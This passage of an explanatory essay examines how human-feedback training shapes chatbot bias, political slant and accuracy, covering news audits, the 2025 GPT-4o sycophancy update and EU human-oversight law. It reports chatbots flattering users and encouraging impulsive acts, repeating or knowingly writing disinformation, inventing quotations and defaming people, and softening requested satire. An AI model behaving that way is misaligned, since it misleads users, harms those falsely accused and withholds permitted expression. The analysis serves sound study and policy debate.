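The models associated African American English with more negative traits and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, they were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. Courts don't use language models to decide verdicts or sentences, so the experiment measures an association and doesn't predict what a court would do. The job results are closer to real use, since employers already use language models to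 screen applicants.

The researchers also asked the models about Black people directly, and the models trained with human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions. The training made no such difference on the dialect test, so it had reduced overt prejudice but left covert prejudice in place.

One can see why from a rater's position. Any decent rater will mark down a response that says Black people are lazy, but a suggestion that an applicant would make a good cleaner looks like ordinary careers advice. As with the reference letters, a single preference comparison can't reveal the prejudice, because seeing it takes two prompts, such as the same application in each dialect.

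A developer could build such pairs into training and penalize the model for any difference in its answers that is due only to dialect. Raters wouldn't have to notice the bias themselves, but someone would have to think of each dialect, name or accent to test. The experiments used models from before 2025, and companies may have made corrections of this kind since. Asking models directly about race would not show whether they have, because earlier models already answered such questions well.

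### Political slant

Training a model to be more truthful may also change its political slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on several popular collections of true and false statements, without teaching them any political preference. These models tended to score left-leaning statements higher. Publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, which was stronger in larger models.

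The lean could arise even if left-wing statements are no truer and the people who compiled the collections were unbiased. A collection of facts may contain more material on subjects where one party disputes the scientific consensus, such as climate change. True and false statements may also differ in style, and a reward model might then favour political statements written in the style of the true ones. Fulay and colleagues leave open what models learn about the relation between truth and politics. They tested reward models, and a language model trained with one may not pick up its lean, as with the country rankings that Starling did not pass on. Still, a developer who replaces raters with automatic checks on accuracy can't assume that this will remove political slant.

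In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political slant in their chatbots. OpenAI asks the model about political subjects in wording that ranges from neutral to strongly partisan, and checks for signs of bias such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. Anthropic gives the model pairs of requests from opposite sides, for example to argue for and against the same policy, and compares how fully it engages with each. In both tests, a language model grades the answers.

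These tests are closer to real use than Pew's multiple-choice questions, and Anthropic's pairs allow a comparison that a single preference rating doesn't. But each company chose its own definition of fairness, so a good score on one test doesn't imply a good score on the other. A model that defended a well-supported claim and a baseless one equally well would also get full marks on a paired test.

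Slant can also be measured by asking readers. In 2025, the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans various models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left, though less so when the models were prompted to be neutral. The Democrats' agreement suggests that conservatives weren't simply objecting to views they don't share. But readers who believe a popular falsehood may see an accurate answer as slanted, just as raters who believe it may judge the answer to be wrong.

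### Why there is no agreed neutral point

All these measures need a definition of a neutral answer. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. A neutral answer might favour whatever most people support, or it might give both sides equal space even if one has far more supporters. It might follow the economic evidence, which could support one side's claims about the effects but can't settle how much unemployment is acceptable in return for higher pay. Or the model could decline to answer.

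Each of these is a reasonable idea of neutrality, and they lead to different answers. The first also requires choosing a public, since the centre of opinion differs between the United States, Jordan and Germany. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to such a question, including a refusal, conveys an opinion. In Kirk and colleagues' conversations, a refusal significantly lowered the score users gave an answer, and a disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it by less.

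A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. There is a good case that an agency serving the whole population should not use a partisan tool, but the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to be excluded, which many Americans would regard as taking a side. Suppliers also have to turn "neutral" into instructions for raters or a test for the model, which again means choosing between public opinion, equal space and evidence as the standard.

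### Whose judgement should count?

Ouyang and colleagues write that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. One view is that the people who use a model should decide how it behaves, which favours letting each of them adjust it. Kirk and colleagues object that a person's preferences can conflict with their own interests or other people's. For example, some of their participants wanted models to behave more like humans, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

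Another view gives more weight to the people a text could hurt. This is well justified for insults and stereotypes, because members of a group often know better than others what is used against them. It is less persuasive for political questions, where nearly everybody can claim to be affected. A third option is to rely on specialists, as companies do when safety staff write the guidelines. Specialists are more consistent, but the 34% disagreement in Aroyo and colleagues' data suggests that their standard differs noticeably from the public's.

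These views can be combined. Specialists could check facts, affected groups could judge insults, and users could set the tone for themselves. This would not settle who should judge political and moral controversies, where no group has an obvious claim to decide for the rest.

### Broader pools, recorded disagreement and public rules

The simplest remedy is to recruit a wider range of raters. Kirk and colleagues estimated its value by letting different groups choose the best model and then checking how well that choice suited everyone else. They used their samples of the British and American public, which roughly match the census. Groups of only 10 people were more likely than larger groups to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 men suited the population less well than one chosen by 100 people of both sexes.

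A model chosen by 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population on average than one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it did worse for people who were not white. White people are the majority, so the population average mostly reflects their ratings. A developer who checked only that average would conclude that the more diverse group had chosen a worse model.

Whichever raters were chosen, Americans shown the most popular model's answer next to those of three others preferred it at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another answer more often than not. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models and trained none, so the benefit of a broader pool in training remains an inference. Their participants were all English speakers who do paid tasks online, a wider pool than OpenAI's forty contractors but still far from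 representative of the world's population.

Developers could also keep the disagreement in the data. If 40% of raters found a conversation unsafe, a majority vote would record it as "safe", even if 90% of a particular group found it unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues publish every rating with the rater's background, so that anyone can see such differences. The method by Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly uses disagreement to estimate a range of scores for each answer. But some disagreement comes from carelessness or a confusing form, and Aroyo and colleagues admit that separating this from sincere differences needs more work.

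When people disagree, a model could adapt its answers to the group it is serving. Santurkar and colleagues tried this by telling models to answer 500 especially contentious questions as a Republican or a Jewish person would, for example. Most models came modestly closer to the group's real answers, but the groups they had matched poorly before were still matched poorly compared with the others. Adapting answers this way could also reinforce people's existing views. A user who always gets the standard Republican answer learns little about what other people, including other Republicans, think.

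The last remedy is to have the public write rules instead of rating answers. In a 2023 experiment that Kirk and colleagues cite, Anthropic had members of the American public propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles using its Constitutional AI method. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles, and performed about equally well on other tasks. People who vote on a principle can discuss it and know what they are deciding, unlike a contractor choosing between two replies under time pressure. However, if the language model that applies those principles has learned to give lower ratings to people who write in African American English, it may break a rule against discrimination while applying it.

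## What deployed chatbots show

Deployed chatbots combine a trained model with a search engine, filters and instructions from the company that runs them. An audit can measure how often the whole product gives false answers, but not how much human ratings contributed to those answers.

### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not try to provoke mistakes. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. In May and June 2025 the broadcasters collected 2,709 usable answers in 14 languages, and 271 journalists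 rated them without knowing which assistant had written each one.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, counting missing sources, too little context and opinions presented as fact as well as false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and Gemini accounted for more than half of them. Inaccuracies serious enough to mislead a reader, including altered or invented quotations, appeared in 20% of answers, with little difference between the four assistants (18 to 22%).

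Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Human ratings probably did not cause this error, since a rater who approved "Francis" in 2024 would have been right.

Ratings may have contributed more to the confident tone that several broadcasters noticed, because raters in experiments disliked hedging. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that they hadn't been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

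The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, which included extra questions from individual broadcasters. The researchers left refusals out of their percentages, but there were too few to make much difference.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, but the share with a significant inaccuracy fell only from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop in inaccuracies could be due to chance. The second round also probably included fewer developing stories, and it used free versions of the chatbots, while the first had mostly used paid ones.

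The broadcasters have a stake in these results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. But their project teams checked every significant issue journalists reported, which should have removed unfounded complaints.

### Known false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on claims its analysts have already found to be false. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), the analysts choose ten claims from the company's database and write three prompts about each. The first asks neutrally about the claim, the second assumes it is true, and the third is written as if by a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. NewsGuard classifies each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and adds only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

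NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table also includes June and July 2025.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. They repeated nearly twice as many false claims but also debunked more. NewsGuard's usual "fail rate", which counts both non-responses and false answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

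Whether the chatbots of 2024 or 2025 did better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a debunk earns one point and a repeated falsehood loses c points, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18c per hundred answers and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35c. The 2024 chatbots score higher when c is above about 0.8.

The choice of claims may also explain much of the apparent trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of false answers at 20% in July, so the rate rose by 15 points in the following month, almost as much as over the whole year. Analysts select claims that are circulating at the time, and some are harder to check than others. Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists August 2025 rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, Pi. Gemini's rate was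 17%, but with 30 prompts per chatbot, it gave only two more false answers than Claude.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The rate was about the same in June 2025, when NewsGuard counted 94 false answers among 330. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in its May 2026 edition, but the public summary gives no overall rate.

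Chatbots may perform worse in other languages than results in English suggest. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited chatbots in seven languages and found fail rates, including non-responses, above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

NewsGuard sells testing to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them. It says its testing reduces failures by two thirds or more. High failure rates are therefore good for its business, and so is counting refusals as failures, since a company needs the database more if its chatbot has to answer every question. This commercial interest gives more reason to question the choice of claims, the mix of prompts and the scoring rules than the analysts' judgments of individual answers.

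In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends using leading and malign prompts on the grounds that some people use chatbots that way. That is a good reason to include them, but they make up two thirds of the test, and nobody has shown that they make up that share of real questions about false claims. The 35% rate is therefore not the chance that an ordinary user gets a false answer, even on these topics.

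For a July 2026 test reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. Its researchers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each claim, but used no malign prompts. NPR, the American public radio network, scored the answers. It counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots' answers met this standard about three quarters of the time.

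NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search results. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, but still debunked most of the claims.

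Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR's examples show why the scoring is debatable. Meta AI attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, and only in the sixth paragraph of its answer did it mention that it could find no official confirmation. Someone who read only the opening would have been misled.

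Repeating the same questions later would not be a fair test of progress, because companies correct individual failures. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. But publishing a correction does not always fix a model's answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about those claims.

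### Requests to write disinformation

NewsGuard's malign prompts test whether a chatbot will help someone deceive others. A refusal is a good result here, but NewsGuard applies the same scoring rules to all three kinds of prompt. It therefore counts a refusal as a non-response, which is a fail, unless the chatbot also says that the claim is false.

The overall rates combine the three kinds of prompt, but they still limit how often some chatbots could have complied with the malign ones. In August 2025, Claude repeated a false claim in 3 of 30 answers, so it wrote the requested falsehood for at most 3 of the 10 malign prompts. Pi repeated false claims in 17 of 30 answers, so it could have complied with anywhere from none to all 10 of the malign prompts. The chatbots differ in how often they repeat false claims, but the published rates don't distinguish those that were deceived from those that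 knowingly complied.

These tests also don't show why a chatbot refuses. Raters may have preferred refusals, or the developer may have trained the model on written rules or added a filter that blocks certain requests. Training on ratings doesn't necessarily make a model refuse, since developers may tell raters to put helpfulness first, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### Changes without new ratings

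NewsGuard attributes much of the rise in false answers to web search, which gave chatbots access to propaganda sites as well as reliable news. NPR's results are consistent with this, since Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Developers also changed their policy on refusals. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 they had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. Either change could raise the rate of false answers even if raters judged accuracy just as well as before.

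An operator can also change a chatbot's political output without training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator adds to conversations. The change required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

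If xAI's account is right, the model's parameters and the ratings behind them had not changed since the day before. An auditor who tested Grok for political slant that day would have found a serious problem, but would have been wrong to blame the raters. An operator can also use instructions to hide a fault caused by training, and OpenAI had done something similar as a stopgap a few weeks earlier.

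### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

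On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal influences what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

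OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.10, while users' clicks favour the flattering one by 0.20. If clicks make up a share w of the total reward, the gap in favour of the frank answer is

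$$0.10\,(1-w) - 0.20\,w$$

With β still at 0.05 and no weight on clicks, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often would end up giving the frank one 88% of the time. That figure drops to 69% at w = 20% and to 40% at w = 40%. The primary signal's scores for the two answers stay the same throughout, but they count for less as w rises.

OpenAI tells its contractors on Project Lily to watch for sycophancy, but users who click a feedback button follow no guidelines. Users are also judging answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy in that situation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the primary signal drew on contractors' ratings. If it did, the contractors' feedback had been restraining the sycophancy that users' clicks encouraged.

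OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one, and they seemed to like the new version. But this comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had just been added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well.

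Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

This episode comes closer to showing cause and effect than any audit, because OpenAI knew what it had changed in training, sycophancy increased after the update, and users got more balanced answers once OpenAI restored the old version. An outside auditor has none of this information. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI withdrew all the changes together. OpenAI says that each change may have contributed, calls this an "early assessment", and reports no test that removed only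 the new signal. Its accounts cover flattery and harmful encouragement, and give no figures on whether the model stated more falsehoods.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It planned to let volunteers try new versions before release, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It also committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user comparisons look good. The testers' unease in April could have stopped the update under that rule.

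## The legal case for human supervision as a safeguard for fundamental rights

OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a release was voluntary, and the company can drop it. Legislators could instead make human judgement compulsory. The usual argument for doing so starts from fundamental rights, the rights that instruments such as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights guarantee:

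1. False and biased output from AI systems can injure people's fundamental rights.
2. People can recognize some of these injuries where no fixed metric can.
3. When people supervise a system, someone remains answerable for what it does.
4. Human supervision therefore belongs among the safeguards for fundamental rights.

The conclusion is modest because it allows for other safeguards and doesn't specify what the supervisors do. It supports RLHF only if rating sample answers is the right kind of supervision, and most of the legal difficulty lies in that question.

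### The rights at stake

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. In December 2025, a steering committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organization behind the Convention, adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which addresses how generative AI affects this freedom. The note describes false answers and non-existent sources as a risk to people's right to reliable information.

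The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't give anyone a right to a correct answer from a chatbot. It binds states, which must refrain from interfering with expression and actively support open and varied public debate. Under non-binding Council of Europe recommendations and UN principles, companies should check how they affect human rights. When the committee wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on a case about generative AI. False output on a large scale may oblige a state to act, but one wrong date from a private company's chatbot does not violate the Convention.

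People have firmer claims under discrimination and data protection law. The committee cites research in which language models wrote less formal and more stereotyped letters for women than for men. An employer who rejects a woman because of such a letter has treated her unequally in a way that courts know how to judge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, so a false statement about an identifiable person can breach it even if nobody acts on the statement.

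Dignity, the first right in the Charter, is a vaguer standard, though a fabricated story that someone abused a child would be a strong candidate for a violation. People need the right to an effective remedy only after another right has been violated. An AI system threatens this right when nobody can find out how a false statement arose or get it corrected.

People are better than metrics at recognising harm that depends on context. A person can tell a slur quoted in a history lesson from the same word thrown at a neighbour. The committee warns that automated moderation without human oversight is particularly likely to harm free expression when it fails to allow for parody, satire and art. Metrics are better at detecting harm that appears only as a pattern across many answers. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against speakers of African American English by comparing probabilities, and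 no single answer reveals it. The second premise therefore supports human supervision for some harms and automatic tests for others.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that the organization's member states adopted in November 2021, asks states to ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. A company is a legal entity, so a court can hold it responsible for its chatbot whether or not anyone rated the chatbot's answers. A contractor who rates those answers does not become accountable to the public by doing so. Human supervision makes someone accountable only if the law or the company specifies who that person is and their decisions are recorded.

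### The optimistic view of RLHF

*Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) makes an early and direct claim that RLHF can protect people from false and biased output. Liu describes seven areas in which RLHF could benefit society on balance, including misinformation and bias. The main evidence on misinformation is that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3.

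Liu makes a more conditional claim about bias, that with "proper deployment" developers could counter prejudice in the training data by collecting feedback from a diverse range of people and balancing representation with expertise. Liu calls the evidence for this preliminary.

Liu also warns that models trained this way can be too obedient, and that propagandists could use them to refine messages faster and to imitate the views and values of the people they target. Knowing that this is possible could itself make the public more cynical. Liu's proposed remedies for disinformation include control over the infrastructure that spreads false content, cooperation between governments and companies, and better media literacy. These remedies have little to do with rating model output.

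InstructGPT supports the first claim better than the second, because it was no less biased than GPT-3 on tests that use paired sentences. Its raters, about forty people, were also not the balanced group Liu had in mind.

The argument is also limited because rights belong to individuals, while Liu defines social impact as the net effect on everyone concerned, compared with a world without the technology. By that standard, a method that prevents many false statements and causes a few is a success. But a person whom a chatbot defames has a complaint even if the same training spared a hundred others. Liu's conclusion could therefore be entirely correct and RLHF still be an inadequate safeguard for that person.

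Writers on AI and law use the term "centaur's dilemma" for the conflict between keeping people in control of a system and getting the best performance from it. Liu suggests that RLHF does much to resolve this conflict, because building human feedback into the system makes it clearer where human control lies. This is right about training as a whole, since raters and the people who wrote their instructions shaped the model. It is much less convincing for a single answer, because the reward model pools thousands of comparisons, and a user who reads a false sentence cannot know which of them encouraged it, or whether any did.

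### What European law means by oversight

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

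The overseers need five abilities, as far as these are appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be free to ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and able to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely by biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the user acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

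Under Article 14, human oversight matters "in particular" where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider who uses RLHF to train a model to make fewer false statements reduces the risk in advance, and the overseer deals with the risk that remains. On this reading, RLHF can help a provider meet the accuracy requirement, but it can't also count as the oversight required in addition.

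Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, organizations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

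Some deployers must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission's text of *Article 27*, from the same month, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. *Recital 96*, also from the Commission's text, gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of these public services. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected and how, describe the human oversight, and set out what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

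These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and the national bodies to apply them were late.

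They also softened a duty on staff training that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. A separate rule still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, but it is still unclear how to test this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognize their own automation bias.

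The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. Under Article 5(1)(d), organizations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The human then reviews that person's case after the decision has been made.

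Other texts use "oversight" more broadly. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 2024, requires the states that join it to have adequate transparency and oversight. The treaty's explanatory report, as quoted by the Council of Europe committee, counts audits, regulators, technical standards and tools for reducing bias, among other things, as forms of oversight. UNESCO's Recommendation likewise includes public oversight as well as supervision by individuals. Oversight in this broad sense covers any mechanism that monitors, evaluates or guides work on AI, so rating could be part of it. But paying raters does not provide the remedies that the treaty separately requires of states, which must include enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority.

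### The rater and the overseer

The table compares the raters of known RLHF schemes with the overseers of high-risk systems under the AI Act.

| | Rater | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release or between versions | While the system is in use |
| Case before them | Sample answers to other people's requests | Output that someone is about to act on |
| Power to stop | None over the running system; scores affect later training | Can reject the output or halt the system |
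| Independence | Works for the developer or its contractor | Often works for the organization using the system |
| Duty to the affected person | To follow the developer's guide | To help protect rights, as part of the deployer's oversight |
| Remedy | Can't correct an answer already given | Can reverse the output in the person's case |

The two roles differ little in independence. The Act does not require an overseer to be independent of the deployer, so a bank employee may oversee the bank's own credit system. Neither role replaces a regulator or a court. The table compares what the two roles can do in principle. Whether overseers use their powers well is a separate, empirical question.

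The overseer has the advantage in the other rows, mainly because an overseer deals with a particular person's case. Raters can also see real cases. The contractors on Project Lily read actual ChatGPT conversations, but they did so to score possible replies. If one of them noticed that ChatGPT had told a user something dangerous, scoring the replies might improve a future model, but it would not warn the user.

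RLHF therefore isn't human oversight in the AI Act's sense. It is more like a designer testing a car's brakes than a driver using them, and we want both. A company asked who its overseers are would be wrong to name its raters.

### A false accusation

A hypothetical case shows how the protections work together. Marta Keller, a bookkeeper from Linz, applies for a job. The recruiter asks an ordinary chatbot about her, and it replies that a court convicted her of embezzlement in 2019, although she has no convictions.

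No rater is likely to have seen a question about Keller, and an obscure person's criminal record follows no pattern that a model could learn. Raters can still help if they consistently prefer answers that make no accusation without a source, because the reward model may learn this preference and apply it to people no rater has heard of. Suppose that users ask about a million private individuals, and that such training cuts false accusations from one in 1,000 answers to one in 10,000. This would spare 900 people, a substantial benefit, but 100 would still be falsely accused, including Keller.

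Keller can't correct the model by clicking a thumbs-down button, because the conversation is the recruiter's and she may never learn of it. If she does find out, the GDPR lets her ask the chatbot's provider to correct or erase the false statement. That is hard to do because the model has no entry for Keller that an employee could edit, only parameters that make the statement probable. The provider could block her name, but this would leave the parameters unchanged and also block true answers about her and everyone else named Marta Keller.

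In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The made-up story included correct details about his family and home town. According to noyb, a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

Article 22 probably wouldn't help Keller, because the recruiter read the answer and then made the decision. She would have a much stronger claim if software had automatically rejected her because of that answer.

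The AI Act would treat the same false sentence differently depending on the product that delivered it. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, but a recruitment tool built on the same model is. From December 2027, an employer using such a tool would have to assign a competent person to oversee it and tell Keller that it had been used. But a private employer would usually not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, because Article 27 doesn't cover recruitment by companies that provide no public service.

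An overseer who trusted the tool would miss the error, just as a hurried rater misses a wrong date. But the overseer has Keller's application and telephone number, and can ask her. A rater who doubted the same sentence could search the web, find nothing and still not know whether it was true.

### When preferences restrict expression

More or better ratings would at least do no harm in Keller's case, but the Council of Europe committee is concerned with cases where training on preferences is itself the problem. Its non-binding Guidance Note deals only with freedom of expression and largely leaves aside privacy and discrimination. It divides the making of a generative AI product into three layers. The first is the base model. In the second, the "tool" layer, developers turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, align its output with human preferences and add filters. The third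 is the finished product, with features such as search and memory.

The committee places sycophancy at the tool layer, where developers adapt models to put the user's approval ahead of facts or a range of viewpoints. In a footnote, it names RLHF as the source, citing Perez and colleagues. The committee adds that later layers can make the problem worse. If the product remembers what a user has said, a model trained to please can use that information to do so. The user may then receive answers that confirm what they already believe. The committee regards this as a threat to the freedom to form opinions, which depends on access to varied sources.

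The causal claim is too simple, since Shapira and colleagues found that optimization could also reduce sycophancy. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits the committee's account better, because the new signal came from users' approval. The legal concern applies even if RLHF is not the only cause, since it requires only that the training can have this effect and that users can't see it.

Filters and preference training can also remove too much. According to the committee, aligning content with human preferences "can cause unjustified interference with the right to freedom of expression". It says any restriction, even one applied through AI, must pass the test courts use under Article 10. The restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be shown to be necessary and proportionate.

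A user might ask for a savage satirical poem about a religious leader and get a gentle one because raters preferred milder language. The aim might be legitimate, since states may restrict speech to protect other people's rights. But a confidential rating guide is not a law that the public can consult. It is also hard to argue that a democratic society needs to soften satire because contractors found it unpleasant, and softening all satire goes far beyond what is needed to prevent harms such as incitement to violence.

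This reasoning has a gap because the test was made for states. A court could apply it directly if a government ordered the company to train its model that way. But if the company chose to do it, the user would have to argue that the state had failed in its duty to protect free expression, which is much harder when other chatbots are available. The committee accepts that people still debate whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. It suggests considering how much a person controlled the output and how closely it reflects what that person meant. The user's right to receive information may be a better basis for a complaint than any protection for the model's output.

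Some restrictions should pass the test easily. From December 2026, the Omnibus, a European Union regulation, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions. Its recitals include training models to refuse among the possible precautions. According to the recitals, the ban is a justified interference with expression because the law defines it narrowly and it protects other people's rights. A developer who trains a model to refuse these requests is applying a public rule, which justifies the refusals better than raters' average preferences would.

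The committee also worries, more broadly, that models used by millions will make people's writing more alike. It cites an experiment in which AI help improved individuals' ideas, but variety across the group fell by 41%. It also cites work on moral dilemmas in which language models were more biased than people towards doing nothing, with some evidence that the bias came from fine-tuning them as chatbots. The experiment measured the effect of using an AI assistant and didn't isolate the effect of training on preferences. The work on moral dilemmas is more relevant, but fine-tuning includes more than human ratings.

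The human oversight the committee wants is different from the preference ratings it criticizes as a training method. It asks governments to set up observatories where independent experts with technical and human rights knowledge continuously test AI products and publish what they find. It also wants developers to keep an auditable record of their fine-tuning and the reasons for their safeguards. The possible remedies it lists include an explanation of how the technology was used, access to evidence, and a power for regulators to take a product off the market until its provider has fixed it. None of these measures depends on raters' preferences, and several would expose cases where raters had preferred bad output.

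### Making the ratings accountable

A supporter of RLHF can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a safeguard that prevents 900 false accusations is worth having, even if the remaining 100 people need a different one. On this view, the sensible response to the weaknesses of rating is to make it accountable by documenting it, auditing it and choosing raters who represent the people affected.

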